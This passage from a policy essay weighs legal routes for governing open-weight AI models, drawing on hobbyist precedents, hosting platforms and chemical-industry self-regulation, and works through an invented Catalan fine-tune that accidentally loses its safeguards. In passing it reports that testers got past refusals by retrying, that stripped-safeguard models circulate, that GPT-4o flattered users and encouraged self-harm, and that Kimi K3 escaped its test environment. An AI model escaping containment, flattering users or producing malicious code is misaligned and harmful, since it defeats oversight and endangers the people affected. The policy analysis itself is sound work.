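The precedents are also weaker evidence than they seem. Six communities are a small sample, and communities whose rules failed early may have left few records. Good accident figures are rare, and the DIY biologists' clean record may be mostly due to how easy their experiments were.

### Who speaks for open-weight developers

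The FAA and the FCC could rely on hobbyists' rules and volunteers because hobbyists had associations that the agencies could deal with. Open-weight developers have no similar association. The closest they have come to a joint statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July that more than 250 organisations signed and Microsoft published. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort to persuade Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed the letter, but Anthropic declined.

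The signatories are a coalition of organisations that make, sell or use AI, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, but also Comcast and DoorDash. They ask the government for computing power, shared training data and freedom from "premature restrictions", but don't offer a safety code that a law could adopt. The open-source foundations that campaigned over the Cyber Resilience Act were more useful to legislators because they proposed different wording.

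None of the leading Chinese developers signed the letter, although Chinese models account for 41% of Hugging Face downloads (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*). An American association of open-weight developers would therefore leave out many of the most important developers.

Developers also lack a shared standard for deciding when a model is safe to release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models in several jurisdictions, describes how widely safety practices differ between developers. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives an example from 2025. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models for extra safety tests, but within weeks of their release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

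This could change quickly. Seven open-source foundations agreed to develop common standards once European law gave them a reason to, and open-weight developers might do the same if a law offered them a formal role.

### What newcomers learn before they start

Someone who wants an open-weight model usually needs only a link, whereas a radio amateur has to pass an examination before transmitting, and a beginner with a model aeroplane once needed a club. Even when a developer restricts the download, Longpre and colleagues note, getting access can be as simple as clicking a button to agree.

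Newcomers can also start with a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, not counting repackaged copies. Other people had repackaged each model 2.4 times on average. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used these models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Many developers of the other applications may have chosen these models for harmless reasons, such as avoiding needless refusals.

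Drones caused the same problem for model aviation. Congress replaced its 2012 law on model aircraft after six years because the law depended on the hobby's conventions reaching newcomers. A similar law for open-weight models would have this weakness from the start, since open-weight developers have never had anything like the club field.

### How far one breach can spread

An operator can stop radio interference by switching off the transmitter, but a developer who publishes a dangerous model can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with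 the larger gpt-oss model, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

This hardly matters for a weak model, since a million copies of a model that can't help with an attack are still harmless in that respect. It matters more once open models gain the dangerous abilities of the best closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate of how soon this happens for hacking.

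For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, some for technically minded beginners and others for experts, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

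Safeguards barely slowed the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times. The open models were also cheaper. One attempt at a long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The estimate covers only hacking, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also doesn't show how soon open models will match the large jump two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. The gap may therefore be wider than AISI's figure suggests.

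Even a one-year gap would be short compared with those in the older cases. The FAA took four years just to publish its criteria for recognising model-flying associations.

### Hosting platforms as a chokepoint

Private use of a model is hard to detect, but a website that hosts a modified model can find and remove it. Regulators could therefore act through hosting platforms, which Gorwa and Veale call a "regulatory access point" in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024). They point out that the riskiest drones and chemicals usually come from regulated industries, whereas anyone can open an account and upload a powerful model.

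A few people seem to do much of the redistribution, which makes the job easier. 10a Labs found that three uploaders were responsible for 52% of the compressed copies of models without safeguards. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found a similar pattern among image generators. They searched eight sites and used an AI classifier to identify 23,947 models that developers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. This definition is broad, since about three-quarters of these models were for sexual or nude images, many of which may be legal, and more than a third infringed intellectual property.

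Removing a model from one site often achieved little. About 41% of the models were copies that a site had taken from elsewhere. CivArchive, a site with no published content policy, still offered 997 models that Civitai, the largest source, had banned. But CivArchive stored many of its files at Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts, few enough for Hugging Face to review by hand. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems, however, and about 80% of the repositories holding these files had an empty model card or none, which gave users little to report.

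Hugging Face does not seem to be making full use of its position. Its *Content Policy* (2026) bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, and the company has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the company was hosting more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Most of these may not break the policy, since their uploaders don't necessarily advertise them for hacking. Gorwa and Veale note that a platform can judge a model's stated purpose much more easily than its likely uses.

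Outside pressure on Hugging Face has grown. AI Forensics, a European watchdog, found that seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). A lawmaker asked what review the company carried out before such tools went public, in a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 30 July. The European Commission was also examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

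Payment companies can apply pressure too. They pushed Civitai to ban models that imitated real people, but users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Hosting platforms are a weaker chokepoint than DNA suppliers. Someone who runs out of synthetic DNA has to place another order, but someone who downloads a model can keep using it indefinitely, and people can share copies without a platform, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA model. A DNA supplier can also compare an order with a list of dangerous sequences. A platform would have to work out what each model can do, and Gorwa and Veale saw little evidence that anyone could easily automate this. They suggest standard "evidence packs" that outsiders could use to show a platform why a model is dangerous.

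Companies that run models for customers are a better target because they can cut off access at any time. Wang and colleagues identified a set of image models and found 3,930 entries for them in the catalogues of just two such companies.

Relying on platforms also gives private companies a lot of power over lawful speech. 404 Media's *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* describes an arbitrary use of that power. A Hugging Face co-founder justified removing one model of the Chinese president by citing a ban on political uses in the underlying software's terms, but the company left similar models of the American president online.

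### Who gains from weak norms

Model flyers had good reasons to write a strict code, since they could lose their insurance or their flying field after a bad accident. Companies that publish open-weight models have weaker reasons, because they compete for users and a strict norm can delay a release while a rival goes ahead. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the campaign behind the July letter, sells chips for running models and gains when more people run them. Its purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentions, would also give it control of the most important hosting platform.

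Companies that sell closed models have the opposite incentive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of seeking strict rules that only it could easily meet, at the expense of start-ups and open models, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Both sides' interests are a reason to look at how well voluntary rules work when profit-making companies write them, though having an interest doesn't prove either side's arguments wrong.

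The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, after a series of accidents that included the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste and pollution but did not specify by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, outside checks were not required, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

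King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that factories had to report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so one pound of the most dangerous kind counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and compared each facility with that figure:

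*relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for the facility's size and sector*

Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies. In the main comparison, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That second test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence about the original members. Neither test showed any evidence that the programme had helped.

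The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox warn that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully, and that their own models explain little of the variation between companies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more directly for differences between the companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

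King and Lenox think poor performers could use membership to improve their reputation without doing the work. They contrast this with the nuclear industry, whose association twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator inspected the plant and shut it down. Voluntary rules may therefore need penalties from "informed outsiders". King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

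Open-weight conventions look more like the original Responsible Care than like the nuclear scheme. Developers decide what to test and what result would stop a release. Some invite outside testers, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, but no convention requires it. King and Lenox could measure the chemical programme's failure because the law made factories report their emissions. Nobody collects comparable figures on the misuse of open-weight models, so a convention could fail for years without anyone being able to prove it.

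The comparison fits companies better than it fits the hobbyists who adapt models for free. But some small developers have commercial motives too. Wang and colleagues found one network of 668 image models whose makers took paid commissions and advertised 914 completed ones.

### Three positions on what law should require

The signatories of the July letter make the most direct appeal to precedent. They recall that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that companies had to control software tightly, and that open-source code now supports most of the internet. They argue that open models let hospitals, factories and start-ups adapt AI to their own needs and keep control of their data, and reduce dependence on a few closed models that could fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release. But they argue that defenders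 need models of similar ability to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that many independent researchers will find more weaknesses than one company's staff. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

Some of this is clearly right. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. The open-source precedent also works well for ordinary products, because a company that builds an open model into its product can test the model and take responsibility for it, as a router manufacturer does for a software library written by a volunteer.

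The earlier communities' approach works much less well for deliberate misuse. Open-source projects can improve security by publishing a fix because most users want to install it. Someone using a model to attack other people will keep the old version. Waiting for demonstrated harm is also more dangerous when the developer can't withdraw the model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a related objection in a July company statement. He opposes banning open-weight models but doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. He thinks tests before release should settle such questions.

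Amodei and MacCarthy both want open and closed models to undergo the same safety review. Their best argument is that many risks don't depend on whether a company publishes the weights. MacCarthy points out that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, much as closed models have done. He would make the review a condition of access to the American market, which would cover Chinese models and give the United States more leverage in talks with Beijing. Amodei would exempt less capable models, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

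But the same test can lead to different decisions for open and closed models. If a closed model is good at hacking, the company can offer it only to customers it has checked, and withdraw it if they misuse it, so a reviewer could reasonably approve a closed release and refuse an open one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) expects open models to need different rules for this reason. Hedlin also wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This would work like the rules on synthetic DNA, where the federal government attached safety conditions to its funding.

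Özcan and colleagues would make a model's release depend on its tested capabilities. Developers of more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. A shared threshold would replace each company's own judgement, including comparisons with models already available, which Özcan and colleagues call "a moving target".

Under such a system, a developer might qualify for open release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments but did not work in one attempt with gpt-oss.

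The older cases support tiers of this kind better than they support relying on conventions alone. Rocket flyers need personal certification only for the more powerful motors, radio amateurs have to pass harder exams for more privileges, and hobbyists don't have to register the lightest drones. The law was stricter where the possible harm was greater, and community rules governed more of the activity where it was smaller. But a model's abilities are harder to measure than a rocket's weight, and they can also grow after release as people retrain the model or find better ways to use it. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated what the open models could do. A legal threshold would therefore need a safety margin, and nobody has yet worked out how large it should be.

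## One open-weight release under each legal route

Legislators who want stricter rules for more capable models still have to choose a legal route for each kind of model. An invented example makes the routes easier to compare.

A company called Larkfield trains a model that is about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six months earlier. It publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, with a model card, an acceptable-use policy and the results of its safety tests. Ines, a volunteer, spends $150 on rented computing to fine-tune the model for better Catalan. She uploads the result to a hosting platform with a four-line model card. A firm with eight employees then uses her version in a chatbot for travel agencies.

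Ines's training has accidentally weakened the safeguards, so her version will write malicious code for anyone who asks in Catalan. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that well-meaning people can weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Someone gets the travel chatbot to write a destructive program and uses it to wreck the computers at a dental practice.

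Under current law, Ines has almost no duties. The table gives one plausible design for each route.

| Route | Larkfield | Ines | The chatbot firm | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Follows a recognised body's release guidelines | Follows the body's shorter rules for modified models | Uses models whose publishers name their guidelines | The body, with the state reviewing the body |
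| Delegation | Submits the model to accredited testers | Submits her version too | Looks for a test certificate | Community testers, who report to an agency |
| Incorporation by reference | Meets the standard that the law cites | Meets its part on fine-tuning | Meets its part on deployment | A regulator |
| Codification | Publishes documentation and handles reports of flaws | Documents her changes and passes reports on | Reports serious flaws to the authorities | A regulator |
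| Exemption with an assigned role | Acts as the model's steward | Nothing | Tests the version it uses, and fixes or replaces it | A regulator, which can fine only the firm |
| Displacement by licence | Gets approval before publishing | May need her own approval | Uses only approved models | A state agency |
| Displacement by ban | Keeps the weights private | Cannot lawfully get them | Rents access to a closed model | The state, mainly through platforms and cloud companies |

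### Recognition: following a body's guidelines

A sensible community body would ask less of Ines than of Larkfield. It might give her a set of harmful prompts to run before and after fine-tuning, which would take an evening and a few dollars of computing. If the prompts were all in English, she would find nothing wrong.

Ines would also have to know that the body existed. Recognition failed this way in model aviation once people could buy drones without meeting a club. A hosting platform could ask her which guidelines she had followed before accepting her upload, although she might just tick a box.

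Open-weight developers have no association for a state to recognise, so a legislature might have to encourage someone to start one. California considered one way to do this in a 2025 bill, under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*). Developers could have released models without certification, but getting it would have given them legal protection.

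The committee feared that organisations competing for developers' business would lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those organisations. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one applicant, could not have changed the applicant's plan, and would have relied on the applicant's own audit of its independence. Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards current while answering to the government. That is a good argument for letting outside experts write the rules, but it doesn't explain why developers wouldn't choose the most lenient ones.

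The legal protection shrank as the bill progressed. Suppose Larkfield's model had a certificate and the dental practice sued the company:

- Under the first version, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless Larkfield had caused the harm intentionally.
- Under amendments agreed in April 2025, the court would have presumed that Larkfield took due care, and the practice could have answered with evidence that it did not.
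- Under the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The last version is close to how courts already treat industry custom. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for roughly this result, since a company that met a good standard could already cite that in its defence. Even the first version might not have helped Larkfield much, because each organisation had to say which changes to a model would require a new certificate, and Ines's fine-tuning could easily have been one of them.

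### Delegation: accredited community testers

The final California law is closer to delegation than to recognition. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must also develop procedures for suspending these organizations, for instance over conflicts of interest. The organizations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors.

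Most of these auditors will probably be professionals. If an assessment cost $6,000, Ines would pay 40 times what she spent on training, so she would either skip it or stop uploading models. But the law's definition of an auditor includes individuals, universities and non-profits, so volunteers with enough expertise could apply. They might charge only their expenses, as amateur radio examiners do.

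Volunteers would have an advantage in this case, because a Catalan speaker is more likely to test the model in Catalan. But there might not be enough volunteers. If one in a hundred of the two million models on Hugging Face needed a test and each test took a day, testing would take 20,000 days, or about 90 people working full time for a year.

Radio examiners also have an easier job than AI assessors, since they mark answers against a published pool of questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A certificate could therefore give the chatbot firm false confidence. The center also gives the best reply, that outside assessors have fewer conflicts of interest than developers and bring a wider range of expertise.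 Their tests can therefore find faults that Ines never thought to look for, even if they miss others.

The testers might then become discouraged, as the radio volunteers did, if the agency or the platform did not act on their findings. An agency could reduce this risk by promising to decide on serious reports within a fixed time.

### Incorporation by reference: a cited release standard

A legislature that doesn't want to create new organisations could cite a standard. TechNet, an industry group, urged California to do something like this instead of passing the first version of SB 813. It recommended using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and said the state's vehicle and air-quality agencies had worked with such bodies successfully.

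A release standard could start from the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI wrote for open-weight developers. But Tse and colleagues point out that a developer's internal controls don't reach the people who fine-tune, host or deploy its model. They think each of those groups needs arrangements suited to its role. A standard that covered only Larkfield's release would have missed the fault, which appeared afterwards. The standard would also need a short part for Ines, with tests in the language affected by her changes.

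Ines's costs would depend partly on who published the standard. A private body might charge for it, and a copy of the NFPA's model rocketry code costs more than she spent on computing. A legislature could avoid this expense by citing only standards that anyone can read for free.

Old editions would be harder to avoid with open models than with rockets. A decades-old rocketry code does little harm because small rockets have changed slowly, but open models improve so quickly that a list of dangerous abilities could be out of date before a regulator finished training its inspectors. *Beyond the Binary* similarly argues that ISO certification is ideal in principle but too slow for AI, and suggests that government AI safety institutes develop thresholds and testing methods in the meantime.

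If the law adopted new editions of the standard automatically, as New Jersey does for rocketry, a private committee would decide what Ines could lawfully upload. Requiring officials to approve each edition would avoid that, but it would delay updates. The delay might be acceptable if the standard required testers to use the newest methods available, because it would then need fewer updates.

### Codification: documentation and flaw reports

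Under codification, the legislature could require everyone who publishes a model to document it and accept reports of flaws. It could also give businesses extra reporting duties.

Chae and colleagues have drafted a model-card template that would suit the first duty. They designed it for models that people modify and re-release several times, often losing the documentation on the way. Its fields match much of the EU's Model Documentation Form, including where the training data came from, what the model can and cannot do, and its intended uses. Ines could fill in the parts about her own changes in an evening and copy the rest from Larkfield. The chatbot firm might have prevented the harm if it had read on her card that she had trained the model on Catalan text and had not retested its safeguards.

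The duty to handle reports could take much more of her time. If a researcher reported the fault to her, she would have to retrain the model, test it again and upload another version, because she couldn't fix it with a few lines of code as a programmer might fix a bug. Meanwhile, other people would keep using the old version. If the law let her just pass the report to Larkfield and add a warning to her card, the duty would take little time, but nobody would have to repair her version. Open-source maintainers already receive far more reports than they can fix, and a new duty to accept reports could create the same problem for people who adapt models.

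Hobbyists are likely to object to legal duties of any kind. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied members of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum about open models. It found that they saw regulation as a threat to openness, because laws can impose requirements that don't work once people have their own copies. One example was the "kill switch" in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. This objection is strong against a duty to switch off other people's copies, but much weaker against a duty to describe a model at release, which Ines can meet without controlling anyone else's copy. Some members refuse to call a model open source unless its developer publishes the training data and code, so they already want more documentation than most developers provide.

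### An exemption with a model steward

Ines would have no duties under a law modelled on Europe's rules for open-source software. Larkfield would be a steward if it published the model without selling it, or a foundation could take the role. The steward would keep a safety policy and a contact address, cooperate with the authorities, and, if it learned of a serious fault, warn people who had adapted the model. The chatbot firm would have most of the duties because it makes money from the model.

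The firm would therefore have to check Ines's version before using it. With eight employees, it could probably run a few hundred test prompts in Catalan and compare the answers with those of Larkfield's original. If it couldn't, it could pay for an assessment or use the original. After the attack on the dental practice, the firm would have to fix the chatbot or take it offline, whatever Ines decided.

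But many modified models would have no steward. Larkfield may know nothing about Ines's version, because anyone can download Larkfield's weights without asking. The July industry letter, which Microsoft published, concedes that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse". Under the European law, small open-source projects such as XZ Utils can also lack a steward, and the law gives stewards no funding.

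A defender of the exemption could reply that legal duties wouldn't give Ines more time or expertise, whereas the firm has a commercial reason to find both. Relying on the firm works well when there is one, but if the attacker had downloaded Ines's version and run it at home, nobody with duties under this law could have stopped them. Giving the hosting platform a role too, such as warning people who downloaded a faulty version, would prevent more accidental harm but wouldn't stop someone who wanted the fault.

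### Displacement: tiers, licences and bans

The tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary* could be a voluntary convention, but it would become displacement if a state set the tiers. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, developers could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to health data. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements "must not be released at all". *Beyond the Binary* sets no numerical thresholds and mostly leaves them to safety institutes working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

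Ines's position would depend almost entirely on the tier of Larkfield's model. If it stayed in the open tier, she could carry on as before, and the scheme would do nothing about her mistake. If it went into the restricted tier, she probably couldn't get the weights because she has no research credentials. Catalan speakers would lose a useful model, and the dental practice would be safer. Approved researchers could still leak the weights, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA model.

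A state licence would raise the same question about modified versions. If each one needed approval, Ines would almost certainly give up. If Larkfield's approval covered every later version, the agency would be approving models it had never tested. As a middle course, the agency could approve the original only if it stayed reasonably safe after evaluators fine-tuned it in several ways, including ways that removed the safeguards.

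The agency would also have to defend its threshold if Larkfield challenged it in court, as rocket hobbyists challenged ATF's definition of an explosive. But that case took nine years, and Larkfield's model would be obsolete long before a court ruled.

A Washington Examiner opinion piece argues that Americans should not need federal permission to publish weights, because foreign governments that want open models would build on Chinese ones instead. Supporters of review can reply that a licence could apply to every model sold or hosted in the country, including Chinese ones, though it wouldn't affect which models other countries choose. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that the current American review of closed models is "voluntary in name only", since companies that refuse may face export controls. On that view, a formal licence would extend to open models a kind of oversight that closed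 developers already face.

A ban is simpler for Larkfield, which would keep its weights private. *The Open Weight Paradox* objects that this wouldn't solve the fine-tuning problem. It cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. If Larkfield offered a similar service, Ines could make the same mistake there. But Larkfield could test her version before anyone used it and could switch it off after the attack.

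Some proposals would restrict only certain developers. According to Just Security, Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants policies to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models (training other models to imitate their answers). A rule based on a developer's nationality would not address the Catalan fault if Larkfield were American, and it could make Ines's version unlawful if Larkfield were Chinese, even if she had repaired the fault. Model aircraft flyers already face this kind of rule in the tariff on foreign parts.

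### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, Gupta, Fuller and Speer call for American companies to release more open-weight models. They argue that developers around the world build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. The leading American companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

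Those companies also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, including to prevent theft and distillation by Chinese rivals. Under the institute's proposal, companies that used this protection would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute expects this to lower prices too, because many hosting companies could then compete to run the same American model.

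Suppose Larkfield had planned to keep its model closed and accepted this trade. It would have to release the model to the public and would bear part of the cost through lost sales. Ines would get a model she couldn't otherwise have had, and she would take on no new duties. Independent evaluators would check Larkfield's version, but the Catalan fault would still appear afterwards unless a separate rule covered modified models.

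The trade works only if companies value the protection. One position in *AI & Antitrust*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November 2026 debate, was that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from illegal collusion. If that is right, Larkfield could cooperate with its rivals without the protection and would have little reason to give away a valuable model. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

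Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Companies may avoid lawful cooperation if they aren't sure a court would find it lawful. A cautious company would therefore value the protection, but perhaps not enough to release its models regularly in exchange. A fixed schedule could also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, much as rocketry associations had reason to approve motors that their members wanted to fly. Requiring each model to pass the evaluation before release helps only if the evaluators are free to delay the release.

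### Which routes fit together

Delegation can be combined with almost any other route, since testers need a rule to test against and someone has to check compliance with most rules. New Jersey already combines it with incorporation by reference for model rockets. A state could do the same for Larkfield by citing a release standard and relying on accredited testers. It could also have those testers gather evidence for a licence.

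A law can codify a norm for some people and exempt others, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. In the example, it could require Larkfield and the chatbot firm to document their models and report serious flaws while exempting Ines. But if the law exempts her, it can't also rely on her to document the Catalan training. Lawmakers would have to choose between protecting her free time and meeting the firm's need for information, or let the hosting platform require a model card for uploads.

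Recognition and incorporation by reference can use the same text until the body revises it. Larkfield would then have to follow the new guidelines under recognition and the old edition under incorporation. The two routes could work together if the state approved new guidelines quickly, or if each route covered a different subject.

A licence requirement conflicts with recognition when both cover the same release, because recognition would let Larkfield release the model lawfully by following a body's guidelines, without the official approval that a licence requires. The law can still use recognised guidelines for ordinary models and licences for the most capable ones. Federal law similarly sets extra conditions for the heaviest model aircraft.

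The Manhattan Institute's trade and the tiers in *Beyond the Binary* could use the same risk evaluation. They would conflict if a model were safe enough to release to approved researchers but not to everyone. The institute wants many companies to host each model and compete on price, which companies can't do if only researchers may have the weights. Congress could let approved hosting companies run such a model, but Ines still couldn't download it.

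A complete ban excludes every other route for the models it covers, because a body, tester or steward would have no lawful release to deal with. It could still leave those routes open for weaker models. People would still use copies they had downloaded before the ban, including copies of Ines's version, and nobody would be responsible for warning the people who had that version.
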